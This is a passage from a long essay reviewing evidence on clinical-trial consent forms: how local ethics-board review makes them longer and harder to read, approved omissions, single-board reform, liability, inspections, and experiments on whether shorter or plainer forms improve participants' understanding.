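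In the Parkinson's trial, 76 percent of the changes involved the institution's standard language, and the rest involved information specific to the trial. The forms became longer and harder to read, and no board made a substantive change to the protocol. The reviews cost $107,544, or about $2,900 per board. *Can multiple IRBs spoil the broth?* (Goldman, 2010) breaks the total down into $82,610 in fees and $24,934 in labor. Goldman adds that there is no evidence that such changes to the forms affect anyone's decision to take part.

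Two larger comparisons measured how much the forms grew. Kass and colleagues, as described in *Informed-consent documents called too long and complex* (O'Reilly, 2011), compared 21 central forms for HIV trials funded by the National Institutes of Health with 103 versions from trial sites around the world. *Consent form heterogeneity in cancer trials* (Koyfman, Agre and colleagues, 2013) covered 56 cancer trials at seven US academic institutions. The central forms for those trials came from research groups sponsored by the National Cancer Institute.

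| | Central form | After local review |
|---|---|---|
| HIV trials: average pages | 16.8 | nearly 24 |
| HIV trials: reading grade | 8.7 | 9.4 |
| Cancer trials: average pages | 13 | 17 |
| Cancer trials: reading grade | 9.4 | 10.3 |

An increase of 0.7 to 0.9 grades is small, equivalent to lengthening the average sentence by about two words on the Flesch-Kincaid formula. But the increase is averaged over the whole form, and most of the text was presumably in the original. If the sites only added pages and didn't change the existing ones, the new pages would have to read at about grade 11 in the HIV trials and grade 13 in the cancer trials. This is a rough calculation, since the sites also reworded existing text, but it fits what Ménoni and colleagues found in France, where the legal parts of the forms were harder to read than the medical parts.

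The four comparisons cover different diseases, sponsors and decades, and in all of them the local versions were harder to read. The three that compared length also found that the forms got longer. That consistency is more persuasive than any single study. Koyfman and colleagues also found that forms for the same trial varied a lot in length and readability between institutions, so patients who joined the same study in different cities got noticeably different explanations of it.

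### Who makes the changes

"Local review" in these studies includes the work of hospital staff who fit the central form into the local template before the board sees it. The comparisons count the differences in the final form and mostly don't show who made them.

At least some of the errors come from staff. Relias Media's *QA program checks consent form accuracy* describes a group that runs cancer trials and found serious anomalies, problems that could affect a patient's understanding of the trial, in 10 percent of its forms. Some came from boards that required local boilerplate. Others came from copying and pasting, and some forms contained a whole paragraph from a different study. The group then set up its own program to check the accuracy of forms that had already been reviewed.

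The group's 10 percent is much lower than Burman's 66 percent, but it counts only serious anomalies. Burman's figure includes any error, even one like a wrong phone number, which is less likely to hurt somebody than a missing side effect.

The requests that boards write down are a more direct record of what the boards themselves do. Kästner, Behre and colleagues (2015), in *Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations*, submitted two studies to 35 boards, 34 in Germany and one in Austria. One study screened children for Fabry disease, a rare inherited disorder, and the other tested a device for removing blood clots after a stroke. No board objected to either study. Fifteen boards asked for changes to the consent documents, 65 in all:

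- 23 concerned readability, grammar or usage
- 15 concerned the content of the information
- 11 concerned data protection
- 6 concerned how researchers would obtain consent
- 6 concerned the storage of samples
- 2 concerned the risks of the procedure
- 2 concerned layout or letterhead

Better wording was the boards' most common request. But Kästner and colleagues didn't score the forms before and after review, so the changes may have made the text easier to read or merely more grammatical. They conclude that the focus on consent documents "shows that IRBs fulfill their mission to protect human subjects." That goes too far, since a list of requests can't show whether anyone was better protected. Nor can a count show how much each request mattered. The two about risk could matter more than the other 63 together, or they could be trivial.

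Boards elsewhere ask for more changes. Kästner and colleagues cite a US asthma trial in which 91 percent of boards wanted changes to the consent form and 43 percent wanted changes to the protocol. In the two German-led studies, four boards commented on the protocol, and none of their comments led to an amendment.

Local boards concentrate on the consent form partly because they can change their own copy, while they can't easily change a multisite protocol that dozens of other hospitals are already following. In Relias Media's *Central vs. local IRB for multisite research*, a researcher named Nelson at the University of North Carolina explains that a hospital whose board finds a major problem with such a protocol will probably just drop out of the trial. Nelson calls changing the local form "tinkering around the edges."

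Researchers sometimes refuse the changes a board requests. In *IRBs tie up study with informed consent changes*, an investigator, Katz, describes boards that asked for wording about injuries in a minimal-risk study that only collected data. Katz suspected that some requests came from clerical staff who mistook the study for a clinical trial, and negotiated with the boards, declining most of the changes. The approved forms would look better than the boards' requests did, and a comparison of texts wouldn't show the dispute. An investigator with less time or confidence would probably have added the injury wording.

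Some rules also make it easier to add text than to remove it. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Organization Policy on IRB Review of Federal-Approved Consent Documents* (2016) applies to federally funded trials at many sites. A researcher who deletes or substantially changes what the funder's sample form says about risks or alternatives must justify the change in writing, and the board must approve it and record it in its minutes. This is a sensible protection against hiding a risk, but the policy has no matching requirement for adding text.

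### Omissions that boards approve

Ethics board approval doesn't guarantee that a consent form is complete. Silverman and colleagues (2001), in *Variability among institutional review boards' decisions*, collected the approved forms from 16 hospitals that were following the same protocol in a trial of ventilator settings for patients with severe lung injury. They checked each form for the basic elements that federal rules require. Only three forms had them all. Six lacked one, four lacked two, one lacked three, and two lacked four.

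A reviewer can look for most of the basic elements with a checklist, so avoiding these failures did not take subtle judgment. Reading levels of forms for the same trial ranged from grade 8.2 to grade 13.4. The boards also disagreed about more than the form. Five allowed consent by telephone, three let researchers enroll prisoners, and one waived the consent requirement.

Silverman and colleagues saw only the approved versions, so their study can't show whether boards had added any elements. But boards did approve 13 incomplete forms, whatever the drafts contained.

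The 2026 study of AI trials found that 21 of its 114 forms (18 percent) mentioned no risks, and that 58 percent didn't explain what type of AI the trial used or what it was for. Most of these trials were low-risk by the team's own scoring, and the posted forms may differ from the ones participants signed. Even so, the findings suggest that not every institution matches the clean record of Albala's department after 1999. The standards also differ, since a form that mentions no risks would match a protocol that mentions none.

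New requirements seem especially easy to miss. *Analysis of compliance and language use in broad informed consent forms* examined broad consent forms from international trials in Thailand that began after the 2018 version of the Common Rule. Broad consent is permission to use someone's stored samples in studies that nobody has planned yet. More than 60 percent of the forms did not make clear that researchers would not tell participants about those studies. The forms generally covered older, more familiar subjects well, such as confidentiality and the right to refuse.

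Local editing sometimes fills a gap. *How WHO Solidarity Plus trial participants in countries on four continents* compared the World Health Organization's central form for a trial of COVID-19 treatments with the edited versions from eight countries. The central form omitted the number of people the trial would recruit. Four of the edited versions omitted it too, so the other four had added it. This is a small improvement, but it's the kind reviewers are supposed to make.

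### Second reviews and first reviews

The before-and-after studies make local boards look nearly useless, or even harmful. That judgment is fair for the job these boards were doing, which was usually to review a form that someone else had already reviewed. In the Parkinson's trial, for example, a board had approved the central form before the 37 local boards received it, so the worst mistakes may already have been gone.

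Kästner and colleagues' results support the idea that the first careful reader finds the most to change. They sent each of two studies to the coordinating hospital's board first, and to the other boards only after it had approved. The first boards asked for 19 changes in one study and 15 in the other, across all the documents. No later board asked for more than 10. Part of the difference may arise because a coordinating hospital's board feels more responsible for the study.

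A first review could therefore remove many errors even if the next 37 mostly add boilerplate. To measure this, researchers would need to compare each original draft and each approved form with the protocol, then count the errors that the board removed, the errors it missed and the errors that appeared during review. Burman's figures cover the errors that appeared during review well, but give little information about what a first review achieves. Albala's files suggest that boards may remove many errors, at least for serious risks, but the files contain only the finished forms.

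The local studies show that repeating the review at every hospital made the forms longer and harder to read and rarely changed the study under review. In the tuberculosis trials, it also left most of the forms with at least one error. Several of these findings were published well before the US government began requiring a single board for most of the multisite research it funds.

### After the move to single boards

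Before that requirement, hospitals were reluctant to give up their own reviews. Check summarizes a 2004 survey of research deans at 88 US medical schools, 76 percent of which had never used a central board. The deans worried about legal liability and about losing their say in the process. In later interviews, board leaders argued that local members know the community and are responsible to it.

Most of the changes in the Parkinson's trial concerned standard institutional language, and Goldman concluded from them that local boards weren't paying much attention to local issues. Those issues can matter. A board in a farming area, for example, might know that many patients can't come to a clinic during the harvest, and might ask the researchers to say how flexible the visits are. Goldman suggested that a central board write the common text, leaving local boards free to look at recruitment, safety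 and the qualifications of local researchers.

A 2010 study summarized by Check found that sites using the National Cancer Institute's central board got their reviews 33.9 days sooner on average, and their staff spent 6.1 fewer hours on each one.

Results were more mixed in a network of reproductive medicine trials. Diamond, Eisenberg and colleagues (2018), in *The efficiency of single institutional review board review*, compared trials at the same six sites before and after the network adopted a single board. The board's own review and first approval took an average of 24 days, down from 66.7. But the whole process took longer than before, with averages of 111 and 123 days, because every institution still required its own approval of some parts, commonly including the consent form's wording. Their requirements varied considerably.

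The single board took over the review, but the hospitals kept control of some of the text, as Sward and colleagues also observed. If the hospital's standard paragraph on injuries or privacy still goes into the form after the single board has finished, the reform did not remove the step that produced most of the changes in the Parkinson's trial. The studies of single-board review mainly measured time and effort, so it isn't known whether the forms now contain fewer errors.

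One objection to a single board is that it leaves only one chance to catch a mistake. If the board for the blood-pressure trial overlooks a wrong dose in the consent form, all 20 hospitals will hand out the wrong dose. With 20 boards, someone might notice. Jerry Menikoff, a physician and lawyer, argued in 2010 that repeated reviews may instead weaken a study's ethical quality because responsibility becomes so diffuse. A board that knows 19 others are checking the same protocol has less reason to read it closely. The Parkinson's results are consistent with Menikoff's view, since 37 boards read the protocol and none made a substantive change, although the protocol may not have needed any.

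## Why boards add text and seldom test it

Most board members don't seem to want long consent forms. In *The Ethics Police?*, Klitzman (2011) reports two-hour interviews with 46 chairs, administrators and members of US boards. Boards generally tried to make forms shorter and simpler, but many interviewees felt they had little power. They saw themselves as "merely following the regulations" and answering to higher agencies.

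People tend to describe their own work favorably, and an interview can't show how a board edits a form. But if these members are even roughly right, consent forms are long mostly because of the rules and incentives that boards face.

### Required elements

Federal requirements clearly add text. The 2017 revision of the Common Rule added four elements to the previous 14 and removed none, although it was also meant to make forms easier to use. In France, the median form grew by a third after a new research law took effect, which is about the most direct evidence available on any of these causes.

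Norwegian forms also grew. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Short and Standard-Length Consent Forms* cites Berger and colleagues' analysis of 87 forms from cancer trials between 1987 and 2007, which found that the forms gained components over time, especially on legal and financial formalities. *A Booklet on Participants' Rights to Improve Consent for Clinical Research* (2012) attributes similar growth to a belief in "full disclosure," which now extends to who can see anonymous data and to the conflicts of interest of people who don't treat the patient.

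But the legal list can't explain most of the length. At a generous 100 words each, all 18 elements would take 1,800 words, while the consent forms for the COVID-19 vaccine trials averaged 8,333.

Templates probably account for some of the difference. Participants at a 2007 meeting on short forms heard that a template with a separate heading for every possible element will always produce a long form with some useless information (Association of American Medical Colleges, *Universal Use of Short and Readable Informed Consent Documents*, 2007). Half of the 18 elements apply only "when appropriate," but once a heading is in the template, someone has to decide to delete it. In the blood-pressure trial, a coordinator who finds a heading on genome sequencing can remove it or write "This study does not include genome sequencing." Adding the sentence feels safer, but it tells patients nothing they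 need to know.

### Fear of lawsuits

Many people who work with consent forms blame lawyers for the forms' length. Klitzman told Undark (2024) that drug companies and universities often want the forms to be legal documents. The magazine had reviewed one patient's 23-page form, which a for-profit company that runs review boards had approved. Nancy Kass, a bioethicist at Johns Hopkins University, says in *True simplicity remains elusive for IC forms* that almost everybody recognizes shorter forms are better. She thinks liability keeps them long.

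*Barriers to Change in the Informed Consent Process* (2016) reviewed 19 publications on what stops institutions from improving consent. One barrier was legal wording that boards and sponsors insert to reduce their liability. Only seven of these publications reported new empirical research, and the other 12 offered perspectives or recommendations, so the liability explanation rests largely on the opinions of well-placed people. A better test would record who asked for each paragraph and why, or compare forms for the same trial in states with different injury laws.

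Norway's consent forms gained legal text too, even though the country settles most patient injury claims through a public compensation scheme rather than the courts. This fits poorly with the theory that forms grew because of legal self-protection. Self-protection is still a very likely reason for the growth, according to the paper that cites Berger's analysis.

A Florida case, described by the plaintiffs' lawyer Stephen Hanlon in an article for the American Bar Association, shows what a lawsuit over a consent form can punish. Flora Diaz was 16 and in preterm labor when she arrived at Tampa General Hospital, where staff gave her Demerol or morphine. While she was drowsy, they handed her a three-page form and told her to sign it or "your baby will die." The form was only in English and written at a second-year college reading level.

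The study compared a steroid that helps babies' lungs mature against the same steroid combined with thyroid hormones. The steroid alone was the hospital's usual treatment. According to Hanlon, the form did not make clear that Diaz could refuse to join and still receive that treatment.

Hanlon sued in 1990 and eventually represented about 5,000 pregnant women whom researchers had enrolled in studies at the hospital since 1986. The women argued that the researchers had violated their dignity by overriding their right to choose, and did not claim physical injury. After about ten years, the hospital and the university whose doctors staffed the clinic settled for $3.8 million, or about $760 per woman before any legal fees. Paasche-Orlow says in the teaching slides *Informed Consent* that the form's reading level became a key issue in the settlement, and that the plaintiffs used it to undercut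 the signatures.

The case partly supports the liability explanation, since one complaint was that the form left out an important choice. One sentence would have covered the omission: "You can get the steroid without joining the study." A longer form would not have protected the hospital, and the plaintiffs also used the form's difficulty against the institutions. A hospital that fears lawsuits therefore has a good reason to simplify its forms and check that patients understand them, since adding dense legal wording could make its position worse.

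This is the winning lawyer's account of a settlement rather than a court's finding on disputed facts, and a settlement doesn't bind other courts. Still, a hospital lawyer could learn from the case that a signature on an unreadable form is weak protection. Few institutions seem to have learned this, since school templates became only 0.8 grade levels easier to read in the decade or so after the settlement.

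In the SUPPORT trial, researchers assigned premature babies to the lower or higher part of the accepted oxygen range. Fewer babies in the lower group developed an eye disease that can cause blindness, but more died. GAO reports that in 2013 the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) found that the consent documents approved by the lead site's board had left out reasonably foreseeable risks, including death. At least 23 boards had reviewed the study, according to the University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences (UAMS).

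Some families sued the lead researcher, an equipment maker and individual members of the board, and lost. Meyer (2015), in *Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment Granted in Looney v. Moore*, explains that such cases are hard to win because a sick participant usually has to show both that they would have refused if properly informed and that the study caused an injury they would otherwise have avoided. The families' expert would say only that the trial had increased the babies' risk. An appeals court upheld the decision and concluded that Alabama law requires an actual injury even when the complaint is about consent.

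The legal danger to a board member may therefore be small, but even a small danger can influence behavior. The Alabama members were sued over information missing from a form, not over the form's length, and they won only after years of litigation.

The regulators also left boards unsure how much to disclose. OHRP suspended its compliance actions in the case while it worked out how to define "reasonably foreseeable risks." It published draft guidance in 2014 and was still finalizing it in January 2023. Without a settled definition, a cautious board will tend to list more risks.

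### Institutional wording and sponsors' drafts

Researchers can find boilerplate by comparing two versions of a form, so it is a well-documented source of extra text. In the Parkinson's trial, 76 percent of the changes that affected meaning involved the institution's standard language.

This wording also tends to be hard to read. In Paasche-Orlow's slides, schools' standard text on medical records and privacy reads at grade 11.6, compared with 9.8 for their consent templates. Only 8 percent of the schools with a grade-level limit met it in their privacy text. Legal subjects can be explained plainly, though. The slides also include an easy-to-follow paragraph on research injuries, which tells participants that they and their insurance company "will be billed for this treatment."

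Boards keep using boilerplate partly because it avoids arguments. Some publications in the barriers review recommended turning more of a board's decisions into standard wording to make its comments less arbitrary. That would probably make reviews more consistent, but it would also put the same paragraph in consent forms for studies that don't need it.

Sponsors' drafts are another large source of added text. Kass says the Johns Hopkins board often tried to shorten forms but could not shorten those drafted centrally for many sites. That frustration led Kass to study HIV trial forms. The forms read at about a 9th-grade level, which made them easier to read than those in studies from 10 to 20 years earlier, but the median form for studies of adults was 27 pages.

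In Kass's comparison of HIV consent forms before and after local review, about 70 percent of the final length (17 pages) was there before the review, and local institutions added the other seven pages. This suggests that a board that can't cut the sponsor's draft isn't to blame for the first 17 pages, but being unable to cut doesn't explain the pages added locally.

Researchers could refuse more of the additions, but accepting them is usually easier. Dolly Katz, the tuberculosis investigator in *IRBs tie up study with informed consent changes*, dealt with 36 boards. None asked to change the protocol or the hour-long questionnaire, but many wanted to edit the consent form. One wanted to change "We are asking you to be in a study" to "We are inviting you to be in a study."

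Katz estimates that answering the boards took hundreds of hours. Accepting their different edits would have required more than 700 documents, since the study needed three kinds of form in ten languages. Katz thinks most lead researchers give this work to the most junior person on the team, who just wants approval and makes whatever change the board requests. This is one investigator's impression, but it would explain why weak requests often end up in the final form.

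### The cost of an extra sentence

Adding text burdens different people than leaving it out does. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the board for the blood-pressure trial adds 30 sentences of 20 words each, and 2,366 people join.

| | Thirty sentences | One sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Words added | 600 | 20 |
| Board's work | A few minutes of pasting | Seconds |
| Time per reader, at 238 words a minute | About 2.5 minutes | About 5 seconds |
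| Time for all 2,366 readers | About 99 hours | About 3.3 hours |

Adding the text takes the board almost no time, but reading it takes the readers about two and a half working weeks in total, assuming everyone reads every word. Someone who skips the new text may also miss the warning about liver damage beside it.

The last column shows why it's hard to argue against any single addition. If one sentence might keep one patient from a serious injury, it's well worth 3.3 hours of other people's time. A board can apply that reasoning to all 30 sentences in turn and approve every one. But each added sentence leaves the reader with less attention for the others, and a board that considers them separately never takes this into account.

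Boards are also easier to blame for leaving out a risk than for approving a form that is too long to finish. If a patient suffers a side effect that the form didn't mention, a regulator can ask why the board approved it. If the side effect was on page 19 and the patient never got that far, the board can point to that page and to the patient's signature. The Florida plaintiffs did complain that a form was difficult, but they sued the hospital and the university.

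This argument about incentives is plausible, and it fits what happened after the SUPPORT trial. It also fits Klitzman's interviews, which suggest that boards may "nitpick" forms without realizing the downsides. But nobody seems to have tested it by watching boards decide whether to keep a sentence.

### What inspectors check

Federal inspections could encourage long forms if inspectors reward complete documents and ignore whether readers understand them. GAO's 2023 report gives this idea some support, but it also shows that inspectors rarely visit.

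OHRP completed 88 inspections between fiscal 2010 and 2021, two-thirds of them in response to an allegation of wrongdoing. Its compliance division had three or four people. In an average year, OHRP inspected less than 1 percent of the boards it oversees, while FDA inspected about 13 percent of the organizations under its authority.

An FDA inspector interviews a board's staff and members and reviews its written procedures, its membership list, up to three research protocols and up to a year of meeting minutes. Inadequate minutes and missing written procedures were the most common failures cited in the warning letters and restrictions that followed inspections. FDA gave its most serious rating in 4 percent of inspections, and it made eight boards stop or limit some of their work.

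HHS's advisory committee on research protections, SACHRP (2023), acknowledged that inspections tend to emphasize what is easy to measure, such as whether enough board members attended and whether the form has the required elements. GAO's examples of OHRP findings include consent forms that did not sufficiently explain the risks, but none faulted for being too long.

Reviews other than federal inspections also focus on documents. Boards' own quality staff check that forms contain every required element. A private body accredits about 200 organizations, and some experts and officials told GAO that its process concentrates on policies and paperwork. The process doesn't include auditing board decisions or talking to research participants.

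A board can have its paperwork in order and still make bad decisions. In 2009 the GAO sent three independent boards a protocol for a fictitious medical device, and one of them approved it.

Even so, the evidence that inspections lengthen forms is weak. Inspections are rare, and schools that OHRP had investigated had templates that were slightly easier to read than those of other schools. Inspections may affect what boards document more than how they write.

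GAO made four recommendations. GAO's updates run to December 2025:

| Recommendation | Progress by December 2025 |
|---|---|
| OHRP should make sure it has accurate counts of the studies each board reviews | Partly done. OHRP had revised its form and instructions, which were awaiting approval from its leadership. |
| OHRP should assess each year whether it inspects enough boards | Not done. OHRP was developing a new way to choose boards and said staff cuts would affect progress. |
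| FDA should make the same yearly assessment | Partly done. FDA had reviewed its inspections but not finished documenting the yearly process. |
| HHS should bring experts together to examine measures of effectiveness, and adopt them as appropriate | Closed as implemented. HHS held the meetings but adopted no new measure. |

The first recommendation matters because the agencies use those counts to choose which boards to inspect. One organization with eight boards entered their combined number of studies for each board, which made each one look eight times as busy as the boards actually were on average.

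FDA's assessment found that independent boards reviewed about half of the research the agency regulates but made up less than 5 percent of the boards it selected for inspection. FDA now plans to inspect independent boards at least once every five years. Inspecting every board that often would take more than 300 routine inspections a year, about three times the current number.

"Implemented" in the last row doesn't mean that anyone now measures whether boards protect people. HHS's inspector general already recommended work on performance measures for boards in 1998, and a presidential commission made a similar recommendation in 2011.

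### Missing feedback from readers

A board can't learn which paragraphs of a consent form help readers if it never hears from them. Nine of the 11 boards that GAO interviewed collected data on their own performance, but mostly on the number of reviews, how long they took, customer satisfaction and compliance with the rules. Only one board surveyed research participants, and it did not survey those at outside institutions whose studies it reviewed.

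*Institutional Review Board Assessment* (2020) also concludes that hardly anyone formally assesses whether participants can understand and use the forms. GAO sampled only 11 boards and didn't choose them to be representative, but they are unlikely to be unusually careless, because eight were accredited, compared with a small minority of US boards.

Practical obstacles explain part of this. An independent board usually has no contact details for the people in the studies it reviews. The barriers review also found that boards lack an accepted readability standard and that their staff have too little training in plain language.

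Testing is possible, though. The barriers review found five tools for assessing consent that had been evaluated, mostly questionnaires. Participants finished three of them in under ten minutes on average. None covers everything that matters, and researchers had used the most popular one only in cancer studies. GAO describes another survey, in which participants report whether they could understand the form and whether it prepared them for what happened in the study.

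Institutions can also test boilerplate before they put it in every form. Duke University researchers wrote a six-page mock form with the university's standard wording and interviewed 470 people about their impressions (Relias Media, *Study offers insight into how subjects feel about standard IC language*). Such a test is worthwhile because one improved paragraph can go into hundreds of forms.

It is much harder to measure whether a board prevents harm, because nobody can identify the patients who escaped an injury. The sponsor, the researchers and the nurses also affect safety, so a low injury rate may not be due to the board. During the last revision of the Common Rule, federal agencies considered a central database of adverse events (medical problems during a study). They dropped the idea after many commenters doubted that it would be a valid measure.

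A research consortium at the University of Pennsylvania describes the evidence on board review as one-sided. Researchers have studied the burdens of review well but its benefits very little. This may make boards look worse than they are, since delays and extra pages are easier to count than injuries that didn't happen.

The lack of feedback is well established, but its effect on the length of forms is less certain. Although missing feedback doesn't add sentences to a form, it lets useless ones stay for years because nobody collects the evidence that would justify removing them.

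### The boards' defense

Boards can fairly say in their defense that other people write the first draft. Stewart Laidlaw, a research compliance official in California, says in *IRB improves consent forms with help from analysts* (2008) that investigators and sponsors tend to use long sentences and technical jargon, so boards often have to simplify the forms. The HIV figures support part of this defense, since most of the pages came from the central drafts. The defense is weaker for the boilerplate and templates that boards and their institutions supply.

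Boards can also point out that studies have become more complicated, which justifies some of the length, but not all of it. A trial with several drugs, repeated scans and stored blood samples needs more explanation than a short survey. But Emanuel and Boyle cut the COVID-19 vaccine forms by more than half, and the originals had more words on privacy than on risks.

The most serious defense of adding text is that leaving something out can injure people. The 1978 form, for example, told depressed patients nothing about the risk of suicide. A few wasted minutes hardly matter by comparison, and a board that insists on the missing warning is doing its job even if the form gets longer and harder to read.

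That is a strong reason to add a warning about suicide or liver damage, but a much weaker one to add a paragraph about genome sequencing to a study that does none. It also doesn't excuse boards from testing forms, because a warning that patients don't notice may protect them no better than a missing one. If the blood-pressure board insists on a liver warning, the researchers could show the form to ten patients and ask what the pill might do to them. If most don't mention the liver, the board should have the warning moved or rewritten before the trial starts.

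## What participants understand and which changes help

About half of people who join clinical trials don't understand that chance decides which treatment they get, and nearly half can't name a single risk. Rewritten forms often raise scores on comprehension tests among people who read them for an imaginary study. In real trials, where staff also explain the study in person, the gains have mostly been small or absent.

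### How many participants understand

Patients in the blood-pressure trial would need to understand two ideas that rarely come up in ordinary care. One is randomization, meaning that chance decides who gets which treatment. The other is the placebo, an inactive pill that looks like the real one. A patient who doesn't understand these may think that the doctor picked the treatment to suit them, or that the pill they take home definitely contains medicine.

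Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, estimate how common such misunderstandings are. *Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) combined 103 studies. *Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) updated that work with newer studies, bringing the total to about 22,000 participants.

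| Share of participants who understood or could do this | Tam and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| This is research | 74.7% | 91.4% |
| Taking part is voluntary | 74.7% | 67.3% |
| Researchers keep personal information confidential | 66.2% | 97.5% |
| The trial compares treatments | 62.9% | 68.1% |
| Name at least one risk | 54.9% | 43.4% |
| Placebo | 53.3% | 4.8% |
| Randomization | 52.1% | 39.4% |

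The overall figure for understanding of placebos, fewer than one in 20 participants, is almost certainly wrong. When Wu and colleagues grouped the studies by countries' level of development, 25 percent of participants understood placebos in the least developed countries, 43 percent in developing countries and 64 percent in developed ones. An average across all the studies shouldn't fall far below all three. The overall figure for confidentiality, 97.5 percent, has the opposite problem because it is higher than the figure for any of the three groups.

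The cause is probably how the analysis weighted the studies. Pooling methods give more weight to results with less statistical error, and the estimated error of a percentage shrinks as it nears 0 or 100. In a study of 100 people, a result of 1 percent can get about 25 times the weight of a result of 50 percent, so a few extreme studies can dominate the average. Wu and colleagues say they used a method that should limit this, but their very narrow margin of error for placebos (4.4 to 5.2 percent) suggests it didn't.

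The older estimates are therefore the better guide. Tam and colleagues also excluded simulated studies, so their figures describe people asked to join real trials, or their parents. They found no sign that understanding had improved over 30 years. Consent forms grew much longer in the same period, so the added length doesn't seem to have helped much.

Results vary a lot from trial to trial. *Knowledge and understanding of information after taking decision to participate or not* surveyed 80 patients who had accepted or declined a trial comparing surgery with radiotherapy for prostate cancer. More than 80 percent knew about the randomization, but fewer than half gave correct answers to five other questions, including ones about the trial's risks and the unproven nature of the treatment.

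### How researchers test comprehension

Most researchers measure understanding by giving participants a questionnaire or interviewing them. For example, in *A randomized trial comparing concise and standard consent forms*, Grady, Touloumi and colleagues (2017) asked people in an HIV trial how the researchers would decide who started treatment early and who later. The choices were the participant's own wishes, a random method "like flipping a coin," the researchers' view of what was best for each person, the participant's ability to pay, and "I do not know." Someone who guessed among the first four would be right a quarter of the time.

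Questions like this partly test memory. A patient might understand the liver warning and take it into account when they sign, then fail the test a month later because they have forgotten it, even though their choice was informed. Another might pass by remembering the word "randomized" without knowing what it means.

The delay between consent and the test makes this worse. In the studies that Tam and colleagues pooled, some researchers questioned people within an hour of the consent discussion, and others waited months or years. One team interviewed participants about five years after the trial. A low score after that long is weak evidence of what people knew when they signed.

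Most tests also don't let people look at the form while they answer. That is a reasonable way to measure what they absorbed, but patients can keep the form and consult it later. If a patient develops yellow skin while taking the blood-pressure pill, being able to find the emergency number matters more than having memorized it.

Scores from different studies are also hard to compare because the tests differ. *Improving understanding in the research informed consent process* (Nishimura, Carey and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 54 attempts to improve consent and found tests with 8 to 80 questions. In some studies both groups averaged below 50 percent, and in others both scored in the high 80s. Differences in how hard the questions were probably explain part of that gap. A comparison between two forms is much more trustworthy when both groups take the same test.

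Asking people whether they understood is easier than testing them, but their answers are nearly useless as a measure of comprehension. In *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms* (Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues, 2026), 95 percent of readers felt well or very well informed, but they answered only 71 percent of the questions correctly on average. Among those who read the longest and hardest form, 93 percent felt well informed and the average score was 66 percent.

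People's opinions are still useful for choosing between phrases that are equally clear. Shiely, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Trial participants' self-reported understanding of randomisation phrases in participation information leaflets*, found that people could dislike a description of randomization that they said they understood well, especially if it referred to gambling or luck. Comparing the blood-pressure trial to a lottery might explain it accurately but put off a patient who doesn't want anyone gambling with their health.

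### Three forms for one stroke trial

Emanuel and colleagues ran the clearest recent test of whether a better form improves comprehension. They started with a 21-page form that the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb had used in a stroke prevention trial with 2,366 participants in 30 countries. They made the medium form by removing repetition, shortening sentences, replacing difficult words, putting the risks in tables and adding timelines of clinic visits. A health literacy company then edited it further, for example by changing "reimbursed" to "getting paid back."

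The short form was adapted from the summary template in the 2024 draft federal guidance. It also used simple words, tables and timelines. The University of Pennsylvania's ethics board checked that both new forms met the regulations.

The team recruited 334 US adults from an online survey panel, oversampling people with little schooling and members of racial and ethnic minorities, and randomly assigned each person one form. Participants imagined being a patient considering the trial, read the form on a screen, and then answered 14 scored questions without being able to look back at it.

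| | Long form | Medium form | Short form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages | 21 | 14 | 3 |
| Words | 7,080 | 3,941 | 1,376 |
| Flesch-Kincaid grade | 10.7 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| Readers | 103 | 107 | 124 |
| Average score | 65.7% | 79.3% | 69.3% |
| Named the drug's most common risk | 31.1% | 68.2% | 57.3% |
| Understood randomization | 57.3% | 73.8% | 71.0% |
| Found the form too long | 39.8% | 12.1% | 16.1% |
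| Wanted more about study procedures | 2.9% | 9.3% | 14.5% |

Readers of the medium form got about two more questions right than readers of the long form, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Most strikingly, fewer than a third of people who read the company's form could name the drug's most common risk, compared with more than two-thirds of those who read the medium version. The team didn't adjust the results for single questions for the number of comparisons, so some of the smaller differences could be luck, but the difference on risk is too large to dismiss.

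The short form had the lowest reading grade and was about a third as long as the medium form, yet its readers scored ten points lower. The two forms were about equally easy to read, so the short form's readers probably scored lower because it left out or barely mentioned some of what the test covered. They were also the most likely to want more information about the study's procedures. If the blood-pressure form mentions the monthly blood tests only once, in half a line, many patients will miss them however simple the line is.

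Readers of the short form scored about the same as readers of the long form, which has five times as many words. At average reading speed, the short form takes about six minutes and the long form about half an hour. A patient who would stop reading the long form on page 4 might be better off reading all three pages of the short one.

The trial can't show which of the medium form's changes helped. The medium form was 44 percent shorter than the long form, almost five grade levels easier to read and better laid out, and it had tables and timelines. Emanuel and colleagues credit the plain language and graphics more than the length. They may be right, but to test this they would have needed more versions, such as the long form in plain words or the medium form without tables.

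Nishimura and colleagues describe an older experiment that tested some of these features separately. In it, Tait and colleagues showed more than 3,000 parents information about risks and benefits online. Average scores were 49 percent with ordinary text, 45 percent with tables, and 67 percent with pictographs, which show numbers as rows of small symbols. Since tables alone were no better than text, the tables in the medium form may not have helped much.

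The readers in the stroke experiment were healthy adults with no real decision to make. Nobody was frightened, in pain or sitting in a clinic, and 84 percent had never taken part in a research study. Some may have skimmed because nothing was at stake, while others may have read more carefully than patients do because the researchers had told them there would be a test. Three-quarters said they read carefully.

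No nurse explained the study to them either. This makes it easier to attribute the differences to the forms, but the team acknowledges that a good conversation might remove those differences in practice. The medium form raised scores, but it didn't help less-educated or minority readers more than others, so the gap between groups remained.

The team didn't register its plan in advance. Registration would have let outsiders check that comprehension was the main outcome from the start. The omission matters less than usual because the main result is large and the hypothesis was simple.

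### Shorter forms in real research

The largest test with actual patients found no improvement from a concise consent form. It was part of START, an international trial of when people with HIV should begin treatment. Grady and colleagues randomly assigned 77 of the trial's sites to use a standard form and 77 to use a concise one. They assigned whole sites rather than individuals so that staff wouldn't have to switch between forms. A total of 4,229 participants completed a survey right after signing.

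The standard form had 5,927 words and the concise one 1,821. At sites with the standard form, 82.0 percent of people answered the question about randomization correctly, compared with 80.2 percent at sites with the concise form. After an adjustment for differences between sites, the result was compatible with anything from a loss of about four percentage points to a gain of about five. The median score on the whole test was 13 out of 16 in both groups.

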